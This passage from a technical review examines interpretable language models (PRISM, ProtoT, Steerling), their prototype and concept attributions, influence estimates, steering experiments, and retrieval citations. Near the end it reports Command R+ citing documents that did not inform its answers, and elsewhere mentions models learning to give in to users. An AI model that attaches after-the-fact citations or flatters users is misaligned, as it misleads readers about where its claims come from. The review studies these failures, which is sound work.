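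Guide Labs, the company Adebayo co-founded, had the same problem with a related model that builds hidden states from concepts instead of prototypes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that when the developers removed the residual, the concepts accounted for 100 percent of the hidden state, but the developers call this "true by construction, not a sign of a better decomposition". They kept the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description, was about 36 percent with it and 31 percent without it.

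Keeping it lets information reach the output without passing through the prototypes, so they are not a bottleneck. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies this problem in classifiers that combine named concepts with an additional channel of unnamed information. In the extreme case, a single number in that channel encodes the answer, and the final calculation is easy to follow but doesn't use the concepts.

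To detect this, Debot and Marra compare a model's normal predictions with those it makes when the additional channel contains no information about the input. The more often the two agree, the less the model depends on that channel. They found that models trained only for accuracy depended on it heavily, and adding a penalty for disagreement reduced the dependence. PRISM's training instead penalizes the length of the residual. This is a less direct safeguard because a short residual can still decide between two tokens with almost equal logits, and a long one has no effect if it raises all logits equally.

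Debot and Marra also point out that a model can use its concepts heavily and still depend on the other channel, which matters for interpreting PRISM's removal tests. Ley and colleagues emphasize that removing the prototypes does far more damage than removing the residual. In the standard TinyStories version, loss rises by 8.08 without the prototypes and by 0.64 without the residual. The larger rise is evidence that the model uses its prototypes, but the smaller one is the better measure of what an explanation based on them leaves out. Removing the residual raises perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6, so the residual is a minor but not negligible part of the calculation.

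Removal tests can also overstate a component's importance. Setting a component to zero deletes its information, but it may also give the rest of the model values that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead replace the component with the constant value that does the least damage. In a test where a small GPT-2 model had to complete sentences with the right name, this replacement did only 11.1 percent as much damage as setting the component to zero, for a typical component.

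PRISM's prototypes feed directly into the output layer, so setting them to zero can't disrupt any later layers. But it also removes an average contribution that probably makes common words more likely everywhere. With the prototypes set to zero, the loss is about 9.3, not much better than the 10.8 from giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. Even if only 11.1 percent of the 8.08 were genuine, about 0.9 would remain, which is more than the 0.64 for the residual. So the prototypes probably contribute most of the prediction.

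The removal tests can't establish whether the prototypes are meaningful, because a model with incomprehensible prototypes can pass these tests just as easily. Without clustering, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 7.92 and removing the residual raised it by 0.61, almost the same as with clustering.

Research on sparse autoencoders gives a further reason for caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders could find them. In the more realistic version, the autoencoders reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly those that occurred often.

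Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on real language models, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which important parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of changing the model's behavior, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A component can therefore seem readable, and even help control a model, without corresponding to anything the model has learned. PRISM trains its prototypes together with the model, so these results may not carry over, but a version with random prototypes would be a useful comparison.

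The best evidence for PRISM's explanations is therefore how close its prototypes are to real contexts, which clearly separates the clustered models from the plain dictionary. But high coverage is easy to get, because it depends only on the single nearest context. A developer could reach a perfect score by copying hidden states at random from the training text. Many unrelated contexts will also look close if most of a model's hidden states point in similar directions.

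Closeness is more informative when the training contexts also fit the tokens that the prototype favors. Ley and colleagues show ten such prototypes from their largest FineWeb model, but they prioritized cases where the contexts and tokens visibly agree, so we can't tell from these examples how common such agreement is. One of the ten responds to contexts where a year should come next, such as "until America entered World War II in". The tokens it favors most are, in order, "1945", "1941", "1944", "1939" and "1940". This prototype explains why the model would write a wartime year, but the other prototypes and the residual have to put "1941" ahead of "1945".

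## Tracing and changing PRISM's output through its prototypes

A PRISM user can see how much each active prototype added to a token's logit. PRISM's developers describe two ways to trace these contributions to particular training texts. The simpler one looks up contexts stored for each prototype. The other estimates the influence of training text, but only through the prototype vectors. The developers also strengthened and weakened prototypes to see how the model's output changed.

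### Looking up stored contexts

Ley and Adebayo store, for each prototype, the training positions where it was most active. When the model writes a token, they distribute credit over the stored positions:

$$A = \sum_i a_i\,\mu_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of prototype $i$, and $\mu_i$ divides one unit of credit among that prototype's stored positions, usually equally. The model has already computed the activations, so the lookup takes almost no extra computation.

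In the earlier example with two active prototypes, A had an activation of 0.8 and B had 0.6. Suppose each has four stored positions, and one position is on both lists. Each of A's positions gets 0.2 and each of B's gets 0.15, so the shared position gets 0.35, which is 25 percent of the total of 1.4.

Such percentages are easy to misread. Ley and Adebayo imagine a medical answer that draws 60 percent from a prototype based on peer-reviewed abstracts. That figure would be a share of activation and would not mean the abstracts caused 60 percent of the answer.

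The formula also does not depend on which token the model wrote. In the same example, B raises the logit of "help" by 1.5 and lowers the logit of "glue" by 1.5, yet B's stored positions get the same credit whichever word the model writes. Weighting each prototype by its contribution to the chosen token would solve this, and PRISM already computes those contributions.

A short list of contexts also omits most of the text that may have shaped a prototype. With 10 billion training tokens and 32 of 16,384 prototypes active at each token, the average prototype is active at about 20 million positions. Ten examples can show what kind of context activates it, but they are a tiny fraction of those positions.

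A close match also does not show that the matched text influenced the model. Ley and colleagues measured PRISM's coverage of 0.987 on validation stories, which the model had not trained on, so searching text that had no influence on the model would also find very close matches.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Adebayo co-wrote, is more careful on this point. It says that its search for similar training text measures similarity, not causation, because a claim of influence would require estimating the effect of retraining. Ley and Adebayo, by contrast, present PRISM as a way to identify which training samples a model relies on.

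### Influence through the prototypes

The second method adapts influence functions, which estimate how giving a training example more weight would change an output. When Ley and colleagues calculate this effect, they let only the prototype vectors vary and keep the backbone, output matrix, residual and activations fixed. In a 124-million-parameter model with 4,096 prototypes, this leaves about 3.1 million parameters that can change.

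At a training position, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to prototype $i$ is

$$g_i = a_i\,e, \qquad e = \sum_y \pi_y W_y - W_{y^*}$$

where $W_y$ is the output matrix's row for token $y$, $\pi_y$ is the probability of that token according to the prototypes alone, and $y^*$ is the token that came next. The vector $e$ represents the prediction error. An inactive prototype has a gradient of zero.

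Without the Hessian and the clustering losses, the influence of training position $s$ on query $q$ is the product of two numbers:

$$(a_s \cdot a_q)\,(e_s \cdot e_q)$$

The first measures how much the two positions use the same prototypes. If the query activates A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, a training position that activates A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 has an overlap of 0.78, while one that activates A at 0.5 and a third prototype at 0.8 has an overlap of 0.40. A position that shares no active prototypes with the query has no influence on it.

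The second number compares the errors. Suppose the model wrote "help". If "help" also came next in the training text, the errors usually point in similar directions and the influence is positive. If "glue" came next, the influence can be negative, because learning to predict "glue" there may make "help" less likely. This method therefore depends on the token the model wrote, unlike the lookup of stored contexts.

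### How clustering simplifies the Hessian

The Hessian for 3.1 million numbers has nearly 10 trillion entries. Ley and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it splits into two parts:

$$H = \eta\,(G \otimes I) + \mathrm{diag}(B_1,\ldots,B_K), \qquad G = \sum_t a_t a_t^{\top}$$

The first part records which prototypes the model uses together. $\eta$ is a constant, $a_t$ is the list of activations at position $t$, and $\otimes I$ means that the same coupling applies to every coordinate of the prototype vectors. Suppose the training text has only two positions, with activations of (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.8) for three prototypes. The entry in $G$ for the first and second prototypes is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the entry for the first and third is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The second and third are never active together, so their entry is zero.

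The other part comes from the clustering losses. It has one block, $B_k$, for each prototype, and each block depends only on its prototype and the training positions matched to that prototype.

The theorem assumes that the same prototypes stay active at each position. For the residual loss, it also treats the activations as fixed. For the clustering losses, the similarities can change, but the nearest matches between prototypes and positions must stay the same. These assumptions are reasonable for very small changes, but a larger change could make a different prototype active.

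Without the first part, each prototype's block could be inverted separately. A block in a model of this size has only 768 rows, compared with 3.1 million for the whole Hessian. Joint use complicates this because moving one prototype changes the best position of every prototype used with it, and those changes affect other prototypes in turn. Stronger clustering makes the blocks larger in magnitude relative to this coupling. If a prototype also points in nearly the same direction as its matched positions, a single number approximates its block well, and inverting the block means dividing by that number.

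Ley and colleagues measure how hard the Hessian is to invert with its condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A high ratio means a small error in approximating the Hessian can cause a large error in its inverse. They prove that, after rescaling each prototype by the strength of its block, the condition number of their simplified Hessian is at most one plus the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled coupling matrix.

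The paper reports that, in a test with 4,096 prototypes, the condition number of the coupling matrix itself fell from about 62 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering. The first figure is hard to interpret because, without clustering losses, the paper's formula makes the blocks zero, so they can't be used for rescaling. The share of coupling from the busiest 5 percent of prototypes is a clearer sign, falling from 95 percent without clustering to 65 percent with strong clustering.

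A Hessian that is easy to invert makes influence scores faster to compute and more stable, but the scores may still not predict the effect of retraining. Ley and colleagues point out that clustering acts much like ridge regularization, a standard penalty that also makes such matrices easier to invert.

### Caching the training data

Only the active prototypes have nonzero gradients for the prediction loss, so PRISM can store a short record for each training position. The record contains the active prototypes, their activations, the next token, a summary of the predicted probabilities and some information for the clustering losses. For each new query, PRISM calculates the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient once, then combines it with every record without running the model on the training text again.

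Ley and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. On the same 20-gigabyte graphics processor, scoring with the cache was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used on large models. Without the cache, PRISM was only about twice as fast, so nearly all of the speed comes from storing the training information in advance. The comparison covers the time per query and excludes the time to build the cache.

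Other methods can also store information in advance, such as TrackStar, which keeps compressed gradients. Ley and colleagues therefore also used random projections to compress EK-FAC's gradients to the size of PRISM's cache. These compressed gradients recovered fewer of the top training sequences than the cache did.

The cache grows with the training set. For 10 billion tokens with 32 active prototypes each, the prototype numbers and activations alone would take about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per value. A developer could manage that, but trillions of tokens would require hundreds of terabytes.

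Caching preserved most of the ranking. The fastest version, which uses one number for each prototype's curvature, kept about 80 percent of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation placed in the top 5 percent. The prototype rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, and more so when they included curvature.

These results are encouraging but come from a narrow test of one small model on simple children's stories, with five query contexts, each covering four to eight target tokens. The results may not hold for web text, where the vocabulary is larger and the causes of an answer are more varied.

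Ley and colleagues also use EK-FAC as a reference rather than as ground truth. Yu and colleagues distinguish tests that compare attribution with retrained models from tests that check whether attribution finds known supporting examples. The PRISM experiment measures agreement between two estimates, so it is neither kind of test.

Agreement with EK-FAC does not guarantee that a method ranks the right passages highly, because both can make the same mistakes. In experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC's top-ranked examples did not always contain the relevant pattern or fact, and adding EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve the results.

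### Reweighting prototypes

Ley and colleagues also tested the prototypes by changing them. They kept their largest FineWeb model fixed and trained a small controller for each of several multiple-choice tasks. The model scores every answer option, and the controller adds a correction calculated from the active prototypes. The controller learns which prototypes to strengthen or weaken from the task's training questions.

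For comparison, they trained a similar controller on the components of a sparse autoencoder fitted to the finished model's hidden states. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Task | PRISM alone | PRISM with controller | Change | Change with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | +2.00 | −1.00 |
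| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Average | 40.58 | 43.30 | +2.72 | +0.32 |

More than half of the average gain came from ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions. The average gain on the other three tasks was 1.5 points. Ley and colleagues excluded tasks with two answer options from the average because neither controller consistently improved performance on them.

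The comparison with the autoencoder may also favor PRISM. The autoencoder had as many components as PRISM had prototypes, but it trained on only 10 million tokens, while the prototypes trained with the model on 10 billion. Some of the gain may also come simply from training on the task, so it would help to know how well a controller works when it uses the hidden state directly.

The corrections are easy to inspect. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the model without the controller chose "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colors and light and strengthened two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". One of the training passages linked to those prototypes explains that incandescent bulbs turn a lot of electricity into heat.

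A reader can use this passage to check the answer, but the system retrieves it only after the answer has changed, and the controller never receives it as input. For another question, about what the green parts of a living thing absorb, the controller changed the answer from "carbon dioxide" to "light". One of the two passages the system offered as evidence was about solar panels. It was related to absorbing light but contained nothing about plants.

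### Suppressing prototypes

Prototypes can also steer a model while it writes. When Ley and colleagues strengthened a prototype for courts, a passage about a new government turned to its legislature, its court system and the state bar. To change the output, they add a correction to the logits at every step:

$$\Delta\ell = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \tilde{a}_i\,W p_i$$

Here $S$ is a chosen group of prototypes, $\tilde{a}_i$ measures how strongly prototype $i$ matches the current text, and $Wp_i$ is the prototype's effect on each token. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the group, and a negative one suppresses it.

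In their largest experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to reduce sexual content. They compared each prototype's favored tokens with a list of keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. The model then continued 50,000 prompts, both with the flagged prototypes suppressed ($\alpha = -5$) and without suppression. Another language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality.

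After suppression, the average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the quality scores were almost the same, at 1.010 and 1.003. Of the 555 texts with the highest sexual-content score, none kept that score, and 475 fell to zero. But about 12 percent of the 17,170 texts that originally scored zero received a higher score.

The quality scores offer limited reassurance. A score of 1 means that a text is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing or sudden jumps, so the original model's text was already poor. With suppression, one continuation of a prompt about pornographic material described Japanese characters and then economic crises, yet it received the same quality score as the original.

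The keyword search also flagged some prototypes related to gender and sexual health. Suppressing them could make the model worse at discussing these subjects, and an average over mostly sexual prompts might not show this. Ley and colleagues acknowledge the false positives and leave better filtering to future work. They found that setting $\alpha$ to −20 nearly eliminated sexual content but substantially reduced writing quality.

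With $\alpha = -5$, the method subtracts five times the estimated contribution of the flagged prototypes, including those that match the text but are not among the 32 active ones. This pushes the model away from the tokens those prototypes favor, rather than just switching the prototypes off. Ley and colleagues stress that they don't ban particular words, but without a comparison that simply lowers the logits of the listed keywords, we can't tell how much the prototypes add to an ordinary keyword filter.

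### What the interventions show

These experiments show that developers can control PRISM's output through its prototypes, but not that the training texts displayed for a prototype caused that output. For example, a prototype for heat may help PRISM answer questions about light bulbs even if the model learned about light bulbs from passages other than the ones displayed.

The effect of removing a prototype depends on whether the residual is held fixed or recalculated. In the earlier example, prototype A contributes 3.2 of the total logit of 5.5 for "help". Removing that contribution while keeping the residual fixed lowers the logit to 2.3. But if a developer deletes A from the model and reruns the normal calculation, the residual's contribution grows from 0.8 to 4.0, and the logit stays at 5.5.

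Ley and colleagues' interventions avoid the problem by changing the logits directly. Their influence calculation avoids it by holding the residual fixed.

In a trained PRISM model running normally, however, the output depends only on the backbone and the output matrix. The prototypes can affect those parts during training, because the residual and clustering losses also shape the hidden states. A training text can therefore influence the output only by changing the backbone or the output matrix, which the prototype calculation holds fixed. The calculation may still identify the right texts if texts that change the prototypes also tend to change the rest of the model in related ways, but only an experiment can establish that.

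### The missing retraining test

Ley and colleagues did not run the most direct experiment, which would be to remove the texts that PRISM identifies as influential, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. They argue that retraining is not the only valid standard, since someone may want to understand a particular finished model rather than what other training runs would have produced. That is a reasonable goal, and the interventions address part of it. But changing prototypes in a finished model can't settle whether training on a publisher's articles influenced an answer.

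Ley and colleagues call further retraining studies an important next step. They note that retraining could change the backbone and thus which prototypes become active, so the same text could have an effect that their current calculation misses.

Such a test is feasible at the size of the smallest PRISM models. *LoRIF* (2026), which develops a more scalable attribution method, reports an experiment that trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 others that each lacked one example. All models for a given seed had the same starting parameters and order of examples, and the researchers averaged the effects over the seeds to reduce noise. They chose the examples to remove before calculating any influence scores, so the test was not limited to examples with high scores.

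Removing one story would probably have little effect on a PRISM model if many others contain the same pattern. Researchers could remove whole groups of contexts connected to a prototype and compare the result with removing the same number of random contexts. They could also repeat Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with PRISM to check whether its scores identify the sentences removed from training.

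### Documents and deeper layers

A retraining test would not solve the problem of explaining more than one token. Ley and colleagues ranked whole stories by adding up token scores, but they don't know whether such scores combine into a coherent explanation of a longer answer. They suggest representing each passage or document by the prototypes it activates and training the model to keep unrelated sources more separate.

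Copied text should then trace back to the same few sources over many consecutive tokens, while a common expression should trace back to many documents. Ley and colleagues propose that a later model treat common expressions separately, so that users don't mistake a widely used phrase for evidence that the model copied a particular document. PRISM doesn't yet make this distinction.

The other proposed extension is to place prototypes inside the backbone. These might show what activated the heat prototype for the light-bulb question, and they could also help researchers see where retraining changes the model. However, the theorem about the Hessian applies only to prototypes at the output, so deeper layers would need a new derivation.

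## Generators built on learned vectors or named concepts

In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) describe ProtoT, a model with prototypes in every layer of its backbone that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Steerling, a model from Guide Labs, splits each logit among a long list of concepts, about a quarter of which have names. Users can inspect the prototypes in ProtoT and the concepts in Steerling, but neither design ties them to particular training texts.

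### Prototypes as channels

In a standard transformer, each layer compares the current token with every earlier one and mixes in information from those that match best. This step, self-attention, takes a lot of computation in long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. ProtoT replaces it with 32 channels per layer. Each channel holds a running average of the text so far and has one prototype, a learned vector that controls what enters and leaves the channel.

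The write gate compares the vector $x_j$ of an earlier token with all 32 prototypes and turns the results into shares $w_{jk}$, which add up to one. At position $i$, channel $k$ then contains the average

$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}$$

where the learned matrix $V$ selects what to store, and $\beta_k$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older tokens. The read gate compares the current token with the same prototypes to decide how much to take from each channel.

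Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, and each token stores a single number. The token two positions back stores 4, with a share of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The previous token stores 10, with a share of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. If $\beta$ is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, channel A contains about 5.2 and channel B about 9.6. A current token that takes 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B receives about 6.5.

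A token's weight halves after about 6.6 positions when $\beta$ is 0.9, and after one position when $\beta$ is 0.5. ProtoT learns a separate rate for each channel. One channel with a half-life of 5 tokens responds to clusters of function words such as "in the", while another with a half-life of 12 responds to expressions of change such as "converted to". Channels with shorter half-lives tend to respond to more repetitive words, but the correlation is weak (−0.22).

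Each channel in ProtoT holds information from the text the model is currently reading. If a user writes about women's sport, a channel that responds to "women" and "girls" fills with information from the user's words, and the prototype only determines which words go in. Training adjusts the prototypes to improve prediction, without pulling them toward real examples or projecting them onto any. Even the sentences that Yordanov and colleagues display for each prototype come from validation text, which the model did not train on. ProtoT therefore sorts the current text into categories and has no past cases to retrieve.

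The prototypes' contributions also don't add up to a logit, whereas in PRISM they do when combined with the residual. Each channel's output passes through further layers, and each token's vector also moves up through the network without entering a channel.

### Quality and long contexts

Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT with a LLaMA-style transformer and with Mamba and DeltaNet, which, like ProtoT, avoid comparing every pair of tokens. All four models had 12 layers and trained on the same educational web pages, totaling fewer than 250 million tokens. In the table, the text rating is an Elo score calculated from pairwise comparisons, and GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

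| Model | Perplexity | Text rating | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 25.8 | 975 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 1,042 | 68.6 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 1,021 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 962 | 64.5 |

ProtoT predicts text clearly worse than the LLaMA-style model, but its generated text was rated 46 points higher. The ratings come from a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, which judged continuations of 100 prompts. A 46-point lead means that the judge would prefer ProtoT's text about 57 percent of the time, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts per pair of models. None of the models wrote well. In one sample, ProtoT kept repeating that "the risk of prostate cancer is higher in men than in women", and the other three models also got stuck repeating themselves.

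Long contexts are a bigger problem because 32 averages can hold only limited information. In smaller models, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the LLaMA-style model's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised ProtoT's from 80.7 to 83.0. Doubling the width of ProtoT's vectors lowered its perplexities to 70.3 and 70.2, so the longer context no longer hurt but hardly helped. ProtoT processed text faster than the LLaMA-style model only from about 32,000 tokens onward, far beyond the contexts used to test its predictions.

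### Naming and editing the channels

To name the prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten sequences that most strongly activated each one and asked GPT-5.1 for their main theme. One prototype responded to contractions such as "don't" and "couldn't", and another to dates and historical periods. For a less coherent prototype, GPT-5.1 gave only the label "educational or expository texts" and counted seven unrelated themes.

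GPT-5.1 also rated how clearly the main theme stood out, on a scale from 1 to 10. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.5, attention heads in the LLaMA-style model 5.0, and random groups of sentences 3.2. Features from sparse autoencoders trained on the LLaMA-style model averaged 5.9 at best. The comparison used all of ProtoT's prototypes but only 32 of the 4,096 autoencoder features per layer, chosen because they were active often or varied most. The researchers consider this choice favorable to the autoencoder, but frequently active features may also be the broadest and hardest to name.

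For the random groups, GPT-5.1 found its "main theme" in an average of four out of ten unrelated sentences, so a language model's ability to name a group is weak evidence that the group is meaningful.

The researchers also tested whether a named prototype affects the words its name suggests. They blocked the write gate of a prototype for female words. In a sentence about inequality in sport, chosen because it activated the prototype most strongly, this lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6 percent in relative terms, from 3.21 to about 2.68 percent. In four other sentences, the probability changed by between −2.3 and +3.5 percent. Blocking a prototype for male words raised the probability of "women" by 17 percent in the sentence about sport but lowered it slightly in two others.

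The results for "New Zealand" are more convincing. Replacing that prototype with random numbers lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 1 to 21 percent. The results for "COVID" are much less convincing. Three models trained from different starting points each developed a prototype that responded to the pandemic, but blocking it in the original model changed the word's probability by almost zero on average. In another of the models, the changes ranged from −22 to +27 percent. The paper's summary reports an average drop of 4.5 percent, but that figure averages the most negative result among the three models for each sentence.

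Yordanov and colleagues call these edits "highly surgical" because they usually changed the whole sentence's perplexity by less than 1 percent. But an edit that barely changes the target word will also have little effect on the rest of the sentence. They advise treating the names as approximations.

### Steerling's concept layer

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model that can trace its output to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. The concept layer sits between the backbone and the output layer, where PRISM has its prototypes. One small network gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1, and another does the same for the unnamed concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, and the layer multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up:

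$$\ell = W\hat{k} + W\hat{u} + Wr$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the sum for the unnamed ones, and $r$ is the residual not included in either. If a genetics concept has an activation of 0.8 and would raise the logit of "gene" by 3 at full activation, it adds 2.4 to that logit.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the developers obtained 33,732 named concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with phrases such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The developers clustered similar tags, discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Almost all the concepts describe content, but about 80 describe tone. During training, Steerling also learned about three times as many unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out.

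A separate model, the annotator, then labeled the training text with the named concepts. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so Steerling has to learn which words express the concept. The training loss uses the probability that the concept is active in at least one token of the chunk. If a chunk had only two tokens, with activations of 0.5 and 0.6, that probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

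The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so a 200-token answer could involve 32,000 contributions. To shorten the explanation, the developers add up each concept's contributions over a chunk and show the largest totals.

### A diffusion backbone

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens, and it doesn't write strictly from left to right. In the developers' benchmark tests, it fills a block of 64 masked positions one at a time, each time picking the position where its confidence is highest. Each token can draw on tokens to either side within its block and on earlier blocks, but not on later ones, so the model can reuse its computations for finished blocks.

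The developers chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a learned way to represent missing information. They use the mask as the baseline for estimating how much each word in the prompt affected the output. The order in which Steerling fills in words also affects which words can help explain others. In "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it could fill in "Australia" first, and that word could then help explain "Canberra". The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, since the developers also added it to smaller models that write one token after another.

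Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. LLaMA 2 7B scored 48.2 percent, LLaMA 3 8B 60.0 percent and OLMo 2 7B 67.3 percent. These models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so Steerling did fairly well for the amount it used. But they also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. From experiments with smaller models, the developers estimate that this reduction does not grow with scale.

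After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 percent for LLaMA 3 8B.

### What the concepts account for

Guide Labs reports that the concept layer accounts for over 84 percent of the contribution to each token on held-out text. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts added 1 to a logit, unnamed concepts added 6 and the residual added 1, concepts would account for 87.5 percent of the total, but only 12.5 percent would come from concepts whose names a user could read.

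The exact sum has the same weakness as PRISM's, because the residual adds back whatever the concepts miss. Steerling's training counters this by randomly dropping parts of the residual, which makes the prediction depend more on the concepts. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is much better evidence than the exact sum that the concepts matter, though it again doesn't separate the effect of named concepts from that of unnamed ones.

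A concept can also contribute a lot without meaning what its name suggests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, an effect researchers call concept leakage. The concept's numerical contribution would be correct, but a user who relied on the name would miss part of what the concept does.

To test the names, the developers showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of the text labeled with each concept and asked whether the words formed a recognizable idea. The annotators said yes in 55 percent of responses and called the words incoherent in 17 percent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. The names evidently describe the labeled text well, but the study didn't test the vectors that Steerling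 learned from that text, where leakage would occur.

Steering is a more direct test. The developers added a concept's vector to the hidden states inside the backbone and checked whether the output expressed the concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers added their vectors. A vector can thus contribute to the logits exactly as the formula describes while the rest of the model does not respond to it.

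Further training that specifically taught the model to respond raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality from 0.97 to 1.06. Before that training, naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality.

In *simulus shortform* on LessWrong, simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make Steerling look interpretable even if the named concepts don't cause its decisions. The steering results partly address this objection, because changing a concept often changes the text. But when no developer intervenes, the backbone may reach its answer in some other way. If it has already computed that a train arrives at 11:05, a concept for timetables may only help pass that result to the output layer.

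### Searching for similar training text

Steerling uses a separate search to find training texts, because the concept layer doesn't identify them. The system averages Steerling's vectors over a chunk of output, and a small network translates the average into the annotator's vector space. It then looks for the nearest of about 11 billion stored training chunks. Compression reduces each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up about 808 gigabytes.

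When the developers searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8 percent of the time, so the compression does little harm. But the test doesn't measure whether the passages found for Steerling's own writing are relevant. The search also makes its comparisons in another model's vector space, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines this type of search as using the model's own encoder.

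The release announcement describes the results as training data that "drove the output", but the search measures similarity, not influence. The later technical report omits that claim.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives examples that vary widely in usefulness. For a sentence about biases in financial decisions, the search returned a passage about how such biases hinder investors, which supports part of the answer. For "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", it returned a page stating that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th. That statement has the same form, but a reader can't use it to check the claim about Obama.

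Guide Labs presents the opening of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational as an example of tracing Steerling's reasoning to specific training data. The results included a page about disproving claims by counterexample and a post titled "Changing culture through language", but neither contains the argument. Steerling's text introduced a proof by contradiction, which is a different method from counterexample, though the first page is easy to mistake for a source because it also concerns proof.

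### Concept names and examples

A concept name describes what many texts have in common, which a single example can't do. If a concept for promotional language contributed strongly to an answer about a medicine, the user would have good reason to look for a more neutral source. A retrieved passage about the same medicine might hide the problem, because the user would probably notice the shared topic before the shared tone. Names could also help explain habits, such as giving in to users, that a model learns from a slight tendency across thousands of examples that each look ordinary.

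This works only if the list contains the right concept. Steerling's named concepts come mostly from the topics of documents, so a habit like giving in to users may have no name and end up among the unnamed concepts or in the residual. A long list of accurate topics could then look like a complete explanation.

Examples are better than concepts for checking facts because they contain details. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris, concepts such as "biography" and "history of science" may be correct without revealing the mistake. A biography that says she was born in Warsaw reveals it, whether or not that biography influenced the model. But an example doesn't identify which of its features mattered, and the Lincoln page shows that format can easily matter more than facts.

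Showing both the concept name and a retrieved passage would help, since a reader could use the name to find the relevant feature of the passage and could tell from the passage if the name is too broad. In Steerling, however, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same annotator supplied the concept labels for training and the vectors for the search. If it confuses two topics, the name and the passage may both reflect that mistake.

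## Citing sources: documents in the prompt and sources learned in training

Many chatbots name sources alongside their answers. In most of them, a search finds documents, the system places them in the prompt, and the model cites them as it writes. Researchers have also trained models to name the texts they learned from, without any search. Either way, the reader gets a source to check, but it may not have affected the answer.

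### Citing retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, usually numbered. The model then writes an answer with markers such as "[2]" after its claims, generating these markers the same way it generates any other token. A RAG system doesn't record how much each passage added to a token's probability, whereas a nearest-neighbor language model can calculate this for each stored example.

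Some systems write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations can't show where the answer came from, because the model had not seen the documents when it answered. Citations that the model writes together with the answer may be faithful, but the model can also answer from its parameters and then attach a document that fits, as in the Berlin example. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

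Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, would cite a document without good reason. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, appended it to a different document and ran the model again. For example, the words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage give no information about which penguin is the largest, so the model has no good reason to cite that passage. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57 percent of cases when the document was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and in 12 percent when it was a random one.

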